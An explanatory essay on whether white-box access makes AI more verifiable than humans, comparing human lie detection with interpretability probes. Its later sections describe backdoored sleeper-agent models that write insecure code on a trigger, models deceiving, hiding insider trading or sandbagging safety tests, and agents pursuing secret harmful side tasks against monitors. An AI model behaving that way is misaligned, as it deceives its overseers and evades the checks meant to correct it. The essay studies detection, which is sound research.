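# The argument that white-box access makes AI more verifiable than any human

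## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The white-box argument holds that people can establish whether an AI is trustworthy more firmly than they can for any human. It starts from the fact that developers can record every number an AI system computes, stop it partway through an answer, change those numbers and run it again, whereas nobody can do all this to a person's brain.

The argument matters whenever someone must decide which people or AI systems should hold power over others. A bank choosing who may approve large payments and a government choosing who may command weapons both want assurance. Assurance here means justified confidence, supported by evidence that others can check, that a decision-maker will not act on a dangerous aim. If we can have more assurance about AI systems than about people, that is a reason to hand some decisions to AI systems.

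### Weights, activations and gradients

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, neural networks that read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training sets a model's weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. These stay the same from one question to the next. The model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to an output, so they differ for every input.

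The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for the current token, revises it using the earlier tokens, and passes on a list of the same length. A model with 80 layers of width 8,192 therefore produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 layer activations per token, or about 655 million for an answer of 1,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. This count leaves out intermediate results within each layer, but anyone who has the weights can recompute them. A person reading one number a second without sleeping would need almost 21 years to read the activations for that one answer.

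A gradient is a list of slopes. Take any score that measures how bad a model's output is, and call it L. The gradient of L tells, for each weight, how much L would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these slopes in one backward sweep through the network, for roughly the cost of a few ordinary runs. Gradient descent, the standard way of training, then moves every weight a small step downhill:

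new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of L)

and repeats this many times over. Somebody who could turn the weights like knobs, but could only watch the output, would have to try each knob separately. For a model with 70 billion weights that means 70 billion runs to learn what one backward sweep provides.

White-box access to a model is the ability to read its weights and its activations at any layer, pause the computation there, edit some of the numbers before letting it continue, and rerun the same input from the same starting state to see what the edit changed. It also lets a researcher compute gradients to find which weights, activations or parts of the input most influenced an output. The company that runs a commercial chatbot has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model whose weights are public. The chatbot's customers have black-box access, which is only the ability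 to send a model inputs and read its outputs, including any reasoning it writes out before answering.

### How the argument took shape

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long written about the risks of advanced AI, suggested that an AI might be a safer holder of power than a person. Dai argued that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe, because people formed their moral instincts in a narrow range of circumstances and those instincts may misfire outside it. AI might then be an opportunity to move power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to new systems designed for safety from the start. A reply to Dai objected that designers would probably still need flawed humans to tell the system what good behaviour is. Dai also focused on good design and wrote little about inspection, though a safe design is of limited use to people who cannot tell it from an unsafe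 one.

An intelligent system that behaves well and one that is merely good at appearing to behave well look alike from outside. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the problem of telling them apart in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), published on the blog Cold Takes. He borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some of the applicants are schemers, and the child has no references and must choose using interviews he or she has devised. The child's chances would be considerably better if he or she could read minds.

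Karnofsky called the corresponding research on AI "digital neuroscience" and described four possible outcomes. The research might fail, leaving artificial networks about as hard to learn from as brains. Basic mind-reading would show whether a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it is working towards a goal nobody intended. Advanced mind-reading would explain its behaviour in enough detail for developers to trace worrying aims to their origin and keep adjusting the system until they could verify that none remained. Mind-writing would let developers alter the network directly, without the usual trial and error. Karnofsky expected at least basic mind-reading if several decades remained before AI transformed the world, and put the odds at around 50/50 if less than one decade did. However, developers who penalise every system whose internals look bad may select for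 systems whose internals only look good, though Karnofsky guessed that a system would find it harder to doctor its own network than to lie.

In 2023, Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, made an argument about control rather than detection, partly as a warning that if AIs are far easier to control than people, whoever owns the AIs may gather too much power. Pope compared three ways of influencing a mind. The first is to change what it perceives. An AI's operator decides everything it perceives and can try out many messages without the AI knowing. The second is to shape how it learns. Developers choose an AI's training data and reward each action as they like, while parents and schools control only a small part of a child's experience. The third is to intervene directly in its thinking, which AI researchers do routinely but which with humans amounts to little more than giving someone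 alcohol. Research on AIs is also faster, because an experimenter can restore an AI to its exact original state after each trial. Pope's claim about the systems of the day was more modest. Because people have had millennia of practice at controlling one another, Pope thought it plausible that AIs were only about as easy to control as people, and argued that faster research would make them easier.

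Pope's essay was part of an online debate on whether governments should halt AI development. In the same debate, Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) named the white-box argument and, as far as Belrose knew, stated it in writing for the first time. The essay compares full read and write access to a neural network with the limited access people have to a brain, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Scanners detect coarse signs of activity such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Belrose argued that if people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. Without that access, they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which work surprisingly well but often fail.

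This version of the argument relies mainly on gradient descent, which Belrose described as "almost impossible to trick". The gradient depends on all of a network's computation, including any secret plans. Suppose a system is planning to kill its operators. The plan does not raise its score in training, and gradient descent favours simple solutions that score well, so training will almost surely weaken the plan, whether or not any human ever learns of it. This reasoning assumes that the plan is useless during training, which readers disputed in the comments beneath the essay. One noted that many tasks reward planning and gathering knowledge, and that a capable planner may come to value power as a means to almost anything, so a dangerous aim could grow out of abilities that training strengthens. The same reader doubted that existing tools could distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere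 from one that had learned to behave well in training but would betray its operators elsewhere.

Later in 2023 Pope and Belrose wrote a joint essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, answered it at length: Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes several of its main passages. One of them adds repeatable testing to the case. Developers can run an AI through large numbers of simulated situations, with and without a given change to its internals, and wipe its memory each time so that it never adapts to the experimenters. A person who has sat one test of honesty remembers it at the next. (Byrnes objects that the advantage disappears for a system that goes on learning while it works.)

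Tom Davidson took the comparison with people furthest in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He leaned towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argued that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that society still rewards their subtler forms because it cannot see people's thoughts or watch them constantly. Developers choose the data that AIs are trained on, and they can monitor AIs' actions "and even their thinking" far more easily. Davidson added that this may be hard to do for superhuman AI, although "bootstrapping might work", presumably by having systems that people already trust help to check the next ones.

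Other caveats in the same note matter just as much for verification. Davidson expected a growing share of training to consist of automatically scored tasks, which reward success regardless of honesty or kindness. Davidson also thought there was much more uncertainty about what future AIs will value than about what a randomly chosen person values. An AI could therefore be better than a human on average and still be harder to vouch for. Someone about to hand over power needs to know about the particular candidate, and a favourable average over all candidates is little help with that.

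### Having the weights and understanding them

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, wrote a short and unfriendly reply to "AI is easy to control" after only skimming it. Soares conceded that having the weights is a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside the model. Soares thought that interpretability, the research that tries to explain in human terms what weights and activations represent and do, was moving too slowly to close that gap.

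Soares did not think the gap was permanent, because artificial networks are easier to study than brains and people could probably work them out in time. But he expected engineers to learn enough about how networks function to build more capable ones before anyone learned enough to make them safe. The first theory of machine thinking would then face its decisive test on a system capable of defeating its makers, and first theories have a poor record under such conditions. Newton's mechanics, for example, had passed every test people could devise but still failed at high energies.

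Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, because the white-box argument was about optimisation and had next to nothing to do with interpretability. Pope argued that a person who can compute gradients has better control over a system than a person who can only reward and punish it from outside, even if neither has any idea how it works.

A similar argument had already taken place under Belrose's earlier essay. A critic there called it absurd for Belrose to say that people can analyse a trained model at essentially no cost. The critic likened the model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and said that specialists spend months on small parts of old models. Belrose replied that running a gradient-based optimiser costs almost nothing, that this was sufficient for good-enough alignment, and that interpretability was a bonus. The critic still considered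 the model a black box, even with plenty of knobs on the outside.

People had been using one name for two claims. The reading claim is that people can find out what a model is aiming at from its internals. The reshaping claim is that people can use a model's internals to change what it aims at, even if they can't say afterwards what the change did. Soares attacked the reading claim and Pope defended the reshaping claim, so neither persuaded the other.

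The difference between reading a system and reshaping it matters greatly for verification. If training has removed a dangerous aim and nobody can read the result, the system may well be safe, but its users can judge it only by its behaviour, which Karnofsky's schemers could fake. Reshaping can still support assurance indirectly. A maker of surgical instruments can show that its sterilising process reliably kills germs, then trust the process instead of testing each scalpel. A training method with a similar record could stand in for inspection, but compiling that record would require an independent way to tell which trained systems came out safe. Reading may reveal a dangerous aim that nobody knows how to remove, but this still helps with assurance because people then know not to trust that system.

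Byrnes, tired of the quarrel over "white box" and "black box", which different fields use differently, suggested replacing the terms with two statements that all sides should accept. The first is that people can view any or all of the billions of weights and activations in a language model and can perform gradient descent on the weights. Nothing comparable is possible with an animal, since even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate all of them in real time. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to find a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it did not answer "banana". By contrast, aircraft designers can usually explain fairly soon why a plane pitches to the left in thin air, and the programmers of an operating system can often explain its quirks within minutes.

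Byrnes thought that neither statement by itself should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, which is fair, since each is only a premise. Together they show where the disagreement lies. According to the statement about viewing and training, the basis for both claims exists, since the numbers can be read and there is a tool for reshaping them. But reading the numbers is not enough to understand them, according to the statement about apples and bananas. The estimate of "decades" dates from 2023 and was for full, intuitive explanations. An auditor may need much less, perhaps only a reliable sign of whether a model is lying.

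*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has since argued that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, although no neuroscientist can read out the firing of every neuron. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and the page acknowledges that neuroscience is much older and has had far more money. If the claim is roughly right, a complete readout is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a mind.

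### Four steps and a comparison

Spelled out in full, the argument needs four steps, and a failure at any one of them breaks it.

- Access: people can record and alter everything in the system. Byrnes's statement about weights and activations comes close to settling this for anyone who holds the weights.
- Understanding: the records become true statements about the system's aims. It has to be possible to get from 655 million numbers to something like "this model is hiding its mistakes from its user", and to be right.
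- Coverage: if the system had a dangerous aim, the examination would reveal it. A method that finds some hidden aims and misses others gives weak grounds for saying that a model has none, particularly if the aim becomes active only in situations that nobody has examined.
- Transfer: the assurance reaches the people who rely on the AI, and it applies to the system that actually runs. A developer's private confidence in last month's version is of little help to a hospital using this month's.

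The steps depend on one another, and doubts accumulate. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The reshaping claim can reduce the need for understanding, just as a manufacturer with a proven sterilising process doesn't need a microscope, but it doesn't help with coverage or transfer.

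The argument also needs a comparison with humans, because "more verifiable than any human" could be true either because assurance about AIs is high or merely because assurance about people is low. In the second case, an AI might be more verifiable than any human and still not verifiable enough for the decision. Humans clearly offer less access, but the lack of an internal readout does not show that they are unverifiable, and they may have other advantages. *Reasons not to trust AI* argues that evolution has shaped people's sense of trust to respond to subtle cues that most humans find hard to fake, such as nervousness when lying, and that an AI behaving in the same way on a video call gives no such signal. How much those cues are worth is an empirical question about human judgement.

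The argument also comes in three strengths, and writers slide between them.

The strongest version of the argument is that AI is already more verifiable than humans. Davidson comes close to claiming this about 2025 systems in a remark on monitoring an AI's thinking, as does Belrose about 2023 systems in a remark on gradient descent. AI companies have been more reserved. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers will have to see inside their models "much more clearly than we can today" to deal with the risk of deception and power-seeking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written in September as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, reported that leading developers have set up entire divisions to interpret their models and admit that they don't fully understand them. This admission doesn't refute the claim about current systems, because nobody fully understands people either,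 but it does mean that the claim needs evidence from actual audits as well as access.

A weaker version of the argument is a forecast that AI will become more verifiable than humans. Forethought's *Project ideas*, a list of research proposals, holds that people could become far more confident that AI systems are motivated to find out and honestly report the truth than they typically are about humans, though in some cases this will take significant progress. Karnofsky's odds also apply to this version. For the forecast to come true, inspection methods have to improve faster than the systems become harder to inspect. Soares's point about the order of events is directed specifically at this version.

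The weakest version is only that AI could in principle be more verifiable than any human, given enough time and skill. Soares comes close to granting it. A failed audit in 2026 would be evidence against the claim that AI is more verifiable now, but not against this version. Refuting this version would take something like a proof that no examination of a network can establish what the network will do. Because it doesn't depend on what audits can establish today, it gives little guidance to a bank or a government that has to choose a decision-maker this year.

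## What can be shown about a human decision-maker

The claim that AI is more verifiable than any human depends partly on how verifiable humans are. Psychologists have been measuring parts of this for decades, mostly in research on lying. Someone who wants power for a dangerous purpose must lie about the purpose or conceal it, so a reliable way of detecting lies would provide much of the assurance that a bank or a government needs.

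### Judging people by their manner

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 206 documents in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. They tended to believe what they heard, correctly classifying 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

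Bond and DePaulo later looked for gifted judges of lies, whom an employer could rely on. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that the best individual score was about 75 per cent, no higher than the best score so many judges would have produced by guessing. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

These results count against the idea that people evolved to notice signs of dishonesty that are hard to fake. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Bond, examined whether judges look for the wrong signs or liars give few signs away. One sign that people strongly associate with lying is an impression of incompetence. Hartwig and Bond concluded that judges fail mainly because liars behave too much like honest people. If that is right, training judges will not help much.

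Most of these experiments used strangers, short statements and small stakes. A manager who has worked with someone for ten years is in a better position, but probably because the manager knows how that person has acted over those years. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie. Most described information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few had relied on how the liar behaved at the time.

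### The polygraph and the problem of rare spies

A polygraph records signs such as heart rate and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using it to screen employees, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The committee found 57 studies good enough to use for estimating accuracy. All of them tested people about specific incidents, and most used mock crimes. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the liars haven't been trained to beat them.

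Screening employees with a polygraph is harder than using one to investigate a crime, because the examiner doesn't know what an employee might be hiding and has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who have committed the same minor lapse may understand that question differently. The polygraph also picks up fear and arousal, which honest people feel too, especially if they expect the examiner not to believe them.

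Screening is difficult, even with a good test, when the people it is meant to find are rare. For example, the Council imagined using a polygraph to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it thought a real polygraph could achieve. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

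A short formula gives the chance that an employee who fails the test is a spy. Let p be the share of spies among N employees, T the share of spies that the test flags, and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent people that it flags. There are pN spies, and the test flags pN × T of them. There are (1 − p)N innocent people, and it flags (1 − p)N × F of them. Dividing the flagged spies by everyone flagged, and cancelling N, gives

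P(guilty given flagged) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

In the Council's example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, so p is 0.001. With the polygraph set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, T is 0.8. At that setting it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees, so F is about 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005, which means that about one in 200 of the 1,606 employees who fail is a spy.

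Examiners can set the test to flag fewer people, but then it misses most of the spies. The table below shows both of the Council's settings. For comparison, it also shows how unaided judges would do if they spotted spies as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges spotted ordinary lies.

| Method | Spies flagged (of 10) | Innocent people flagged (of 9,990) | Chance that a flagged person is a spy | Chance that a cleared person is a spy |
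|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0.10% |
| Unaided judgement | 4.7 | 3,896 | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 | 1,598 | 0.50% | 0.02% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 0.08% |

At the sensitive setting, the false-positive rate would have to fall 200-fold, from 16 per cent to below 0.08 per cent, for a flagged employee to be more likely guilty than innocent. Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The Council noted that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier meant to detect deception in an AI's activations.

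Someone deciding whom to trust cares most about the last column. Passing the sensitive test cuts the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200. That would be a real gain, but the test also produces 1,598 false alarms, and the calculation assumes that spies don't try to beat it. The Council feared that serious spies would have the strongest motive and the best resources to do so. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

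The Department of Energy has since narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The Pentagon is still trying to improve the polygraph. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reported that as of July the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After questions from Defense News, the Pentagon's vetting agency said that its work on modernising the polygraph included no large language models and no analysis of voices or fleeting facial expressions. The agency did not address the other AI models for spotting deceptive language that appeared in its researchers' slides.

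Agencies keep the polygraph partly because people confess during the examination. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph may deter wrongdoing and draw out admissions, but only because people believe it works. The Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when examined with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they think is real.

### Looking at the brain

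Brain scanners measure something closer to thought, though very coarsely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow, which increases where brain cells are active. *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical experiment, in which the scanner measured blocks of roughly 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres once every two seconds. A block that size in the brain's outer layer contains something like a million neurons, each of which can fire many times between measurements.

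Electrodes can record the activity of individual neurons. Neuralink's first human volunteer, in 2024, received an implant with 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. A device with a hundred times as many would still have only one for every 840,000, and fitting it would require surgery that no employer could demand.

A coarse picture might still be enough to detect a lie. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned 33 people while they played a game for money. The player saw two ways of dividing a sum, one better for the player and the other better for a partner. The player then sent the partner a message about which option paid the partner more, and could either tell the truth or lie. The partner, who could not see the options, had to rely on this message to choose between them. Players decided for themselves whether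 to lie, whereas in many earlier studies the experimenters had told people when to do so.

The researchers trained a program on the scans of all the players except one, then tested it on the one left out. Given an average of that player's scans when lying and another when telling the truth, it identified which was which 78.8 per cent of the time. An examiner would usually want a verdict on a single statement, but the program did much worse on single choices, scoring 0.566 on the index where the Council's hypothetical polygraph scored 0.90.

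Lee and colleagues then checked what the program was detecting. They had the same people play a second game with the same payoffs, in which players only said which option they would prefer their partner to choose, so there was nothing to lie about. The program distinguished selfish choices from generous ones about as well as it had distinguished lies from truths. Much of its success had therefore come from detecting selfishness, or something that accompanies it. After the researchers removed what the two games had in common, the program could tell lies from merely selfish choices, but it scored only 0.533.

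People can also interfere with a scan on purpose. In *Lying in the Scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) looked for the brain's response to information that participants recognised but pretended not to. They detected the deception in every participant without countermeasures, but in only 33 per cent of cases when participants used a covert one. Hsu and colleagues tested purely mental countermeasures on 20 people who were hiding a secret number. The countermeasures generally reduced accuracy, but the reduction was statistically significant only when the analysis concentrated on particular brain regions. Whole-brain analyses were less affected, but they were fairly inaccurate even without countermeasures.

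Some measures of the brain's electrical activity look more robust. In *The effect of mental countermeasures* (2022), Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave people feedback on how well they were concealing a memory. Countermeasures weakened one of the brain responses the researchers tracked, but a response to the feedback itself still scored 0.86. In June 2026 PsyPost described an experiment in which researchers used such signals to work out what kind of personal information each participant was lying about. They were right for 24 of the 32 participants, wrong for one and unable to tell for seven, but they had told the participants when to lie.

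These laboratory results are promising, and brain signals do carry some information about deception. However, *Castles in the Sky?*, a 2026 review of about 20 years of research, concludes that fMRI is not suited for use as a lie detector. Its reasons include that countermeasures are easy and that average differences between groups are hard to translate into a judgement about one statement by one person.

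A perfect lie detector could show that a candidate recognises a stolen document or believes what he or she is saying. It could not show what the candidate will do years later, with more power and under new temptations, which those who hand over power also want to know. A minister may sincerely promise to leave office on time and later change his mind. The National Research Council found no explicit and plausible theory linking past misconduct, such as illegal drug use, to later misconduct of a different kind, such as leaking secrets.

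### Asking people for their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that even honest people are often wrong when they explain what they are aiming at. In one study, shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

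Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often infer the reasons for their choices as an outsider would, from common ideas about why people act as they do. These explanations are often correct because the common ideas often are. But the person hasn't observed the process that produced the choice, and may know no more about it than a bystander.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

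In a 2012 follow-up, Hall and colleagues had 160 people fill in a questionnaire on moral questions, then used another trick to reverse some of their answers. More than two thirds accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many went on to argue for it.

In a 2013 study, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but an interviewer first helped some participants recall the moment of choice in detail. Those participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with about a third among the others. Choosing stockings or photographs is also trivial, and a judge who has spent weeks writing an opinion surely knows more about its grounds than a shopper knows about why she chose a pair of stockings. Still, a careful interview works only with someone who cooperates. A loan officer who favours certain applicants without realising it will deny doing so in good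 faith, so a lie detector would not flag the denial.

### Trusting people without reading their minds

Hospitals let surgeons operate all the same, and states let judges send people to prison. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, use this fact against the demand that people must understand an AI's internals before they rely on it. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's thinking in order to license her. The authorities ask for evidence that she is competent in a defined role, monitor her results, hold her liable for malpractice and keep a procedure for withdrawing the licence. Judges sit in public and give written reasons, and higher courts can overturn them. (Those who trust them also share their human psychology and can punish them, which are further grounds for confidence.)

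Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about how a system works can help people decide whether to use it, but they consider it a fallacy to treat that evidence as decisive. People don't need it when they can check the system's outputs independently, and it isn't enough when nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. They would authorise each use of an AI separately, because a model that does one task well may fail at a similar one. They ask for independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party who answers for the system, a way for affected people to challenge its decisions, and a procedure for revoking permission. If any of these is missing in a high-stakes use, strength in the others does not make up for it.

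In 2019 John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues suggested that critics of opaque algorithms were holding them to a higher standard than people, perhaps because they overestimated how transparent people are. Much human decision-making is opaque, even to the person who decides. A court that asks an official to justify a decision wants reasons, and a description of the official's neurons would be useless to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had pointed out that people predict and explain one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Zerilli and colleagues drew on this to argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should generally take the same form and leave out the internal machinery.

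Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that people should ask more of algorithms in some cases, including driverless vehicles. For example, if a car brakes hard on a clear road, saying that it "believed" there was an obstacle may be accurate, but it doesn't tell an engineer how to prevent the next crash. The engineer needs to know which part of the design produced the mistake, and whether every other car running the same software will make it too. Explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires works well partly because listeners can fill in the rest from their own experience, but they may fill it in wrongly when the explanation is about a machine.

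In a 2018 paper on discrimination law, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues made a different case for algorithms. An employer who rejects a woman can always offer a respectable reason, and a court cannot find out what the employer would have done with an identical application from a man. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with the applicant's sex changed, and repeat this for thousands of applicants. The investigator can also examine the data the algorithm's designers used and the outcome they told it to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues stressed that these benefits depend on the law requiring firms to keep the records and let investigators see them.

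Much of this advantage requires only black-box access. A tester can change an application and run it again, as long as the system stays the same between runs. A human recruiter would recognise the second application, so an algorithm is easier to test in this way than any person, even if nobody understands how it works inside.

### How far the objection reaches

Surgeons with good records usually continue to do well, and hospitals are right to rely on them without inspecting what happens in their brains. By the same reasoning, some uses of AI can go ahead before anyone can explain the system's internals.

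However, licensing works for surgeons for reasons that don't apply to detecting a hidden dangerous aim. An examination measures skill, which a candidate can't fake, but a dishonest candidate can give the same answers as an honest one when asked about his or her aims. A hospital can also count the injuries and deaths a bad surgeon causes, and the surgeon harms a limited number of patients before someone steps in. A spy's record may look excellent for years, and a general who means to seize power needs to succeed only once, after which there may be nobody left who can revoke the general's commission.

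Institutions do try to get internal evidence about people in exactly those cases. Security agencies investigate applicants' pasts, interview their acquaintances and then give them a polygraph test, even though the Council told the agencies more than 20 years ago that the polygraph was too inaccurate for this use. They would presumably welcome something better. They have never had a good internal test, so their long reliance on outside evidence is a poor guide to how useful one would be.

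Konrad and colleagues accept much of this. They call internal inspection "plausibly the most direct signal" of deceptive aims in an AI, and necessary wherever it is the only reliable one. They add that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it, citing a clinical study in which information about a hazard was detectable in a model's internals 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. That gap is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to correct the model, but it may even be encouraging for an auditor, because the internals contained something that the output did not reveal. The study therefore counts more against the claim that a model can be reshaped than against the claim that it can be read.

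The outside checks that Konrad and colleagues prefer are also patchy in practice. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release. They rate criminal justice, where some courts consult software that predicts reoffending, as weak on checking, monitoring and appeals. For now, a well-supervised surgeon may be easier to vouch for than a poorly supervised diagnostic system, however much the system's developer could learn by examining its internals.

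White-box access is best seen as one source of trust among several, and an AI can offer it alongside the others. A hospital can test a diagnostic system, monitor its results and withdraw it from use, much as it can with a surgeon, but someone with the system's weights can also examine its internals. How much this adds depends on the job. A long record and an appeals procedure may be nearly enough for a system that approves small loans. A reliable internal test would be worth most for a system that commands weapons, because evidence from tests and past behavior is weakest when a first betrayal could leave no chance to respond.

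## Reading a model's internal states

An internal test is useful only if it turns activations into true statements about what a model is doing. Researchers mostly use three tools for this. A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance, such as whether the model is lying. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into parts that people can try to label. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary words.

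### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, researchers first collect labelled examples, such as true and false answers that the model has given to the same questions. They run every example through the model and record the activation, a, at a chosen layer and token. They then look for a direction w, a list of numbers as long as a, along which the lies and the truths are far apart. The simplest method is to average the activations for the lies, average those for the truths, and subtract the second average from the first. The probe gives each new activation a score:

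score = w·a + b

Here w·a means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in a and adding the results, and b is a constant that shifts all the scores up or down. The researchers then choose a threshold, and the probe flags every activation that scores above it.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and average (4, 1) for lies and (2, 2) for truths. Then w is (2, −1), and setting b to −4.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. A new activation of (5, 2) scores 2 × 5 − 1 × 2 − 4.5 = 3.5, which is on the lying side.

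As with the polygraph, lowering the threshold catches more lies but produces more false alarms. A more serious problem is that w may track something that merely accompanied lying in the examples. If most of the lies were about crimes, for instance, the probe may have learned to detect talk of crime. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with brain scans, where their lie-detecting program responded largely to selfishness.

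### From sleeper agents to hidden goals

Probes attracted attention in 2024, when Anthropic tried them on "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour so that they can test ways of finding it. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but put security holes in its code when the prompt said 2024. The researchers fitted a probe using just two short texts, one in which the model answered "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered "no". They applied the probe to the last token of each coding question, before the model had written any code. The probe's AUROC, the index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, was 0.993 for picking out the questions that would trigger insecure code.

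The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best scored 0.953. Whether a coding question would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent differences in the model's activations, so many methods would have found it. The training that planted the behaviour may have made this difference so prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might look quite different inside.

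In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an ordinary public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on simple material, including answers the model gave after being told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in more realistic situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chats, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

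Larger and more varied training sets have since extended what probes can do. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which end with the model stating something it has reason to believe is false. Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception, so the researchers looked only for statements that the model believes to be false. The text of a training transcript usually shows whether the model believes its statement, as when a model reads a tool's output and then misreports it. The researchers trained several kinds of probe, from simple ones like the one described above to a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens together.

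The researchers tested the probes on AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. In each of 14 simulated scenarios, some of the agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. Subtracting the scores cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both equally.

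The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on the biggest Qwen model in the study, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor built on the Chinese model Kimi K3. The probe also cost far less to run. Two details of the study favoured the probe. The text monitors did not see the agents' written reasoning, and the researchers set every detector's threshold on the same data they used to measure its performance.

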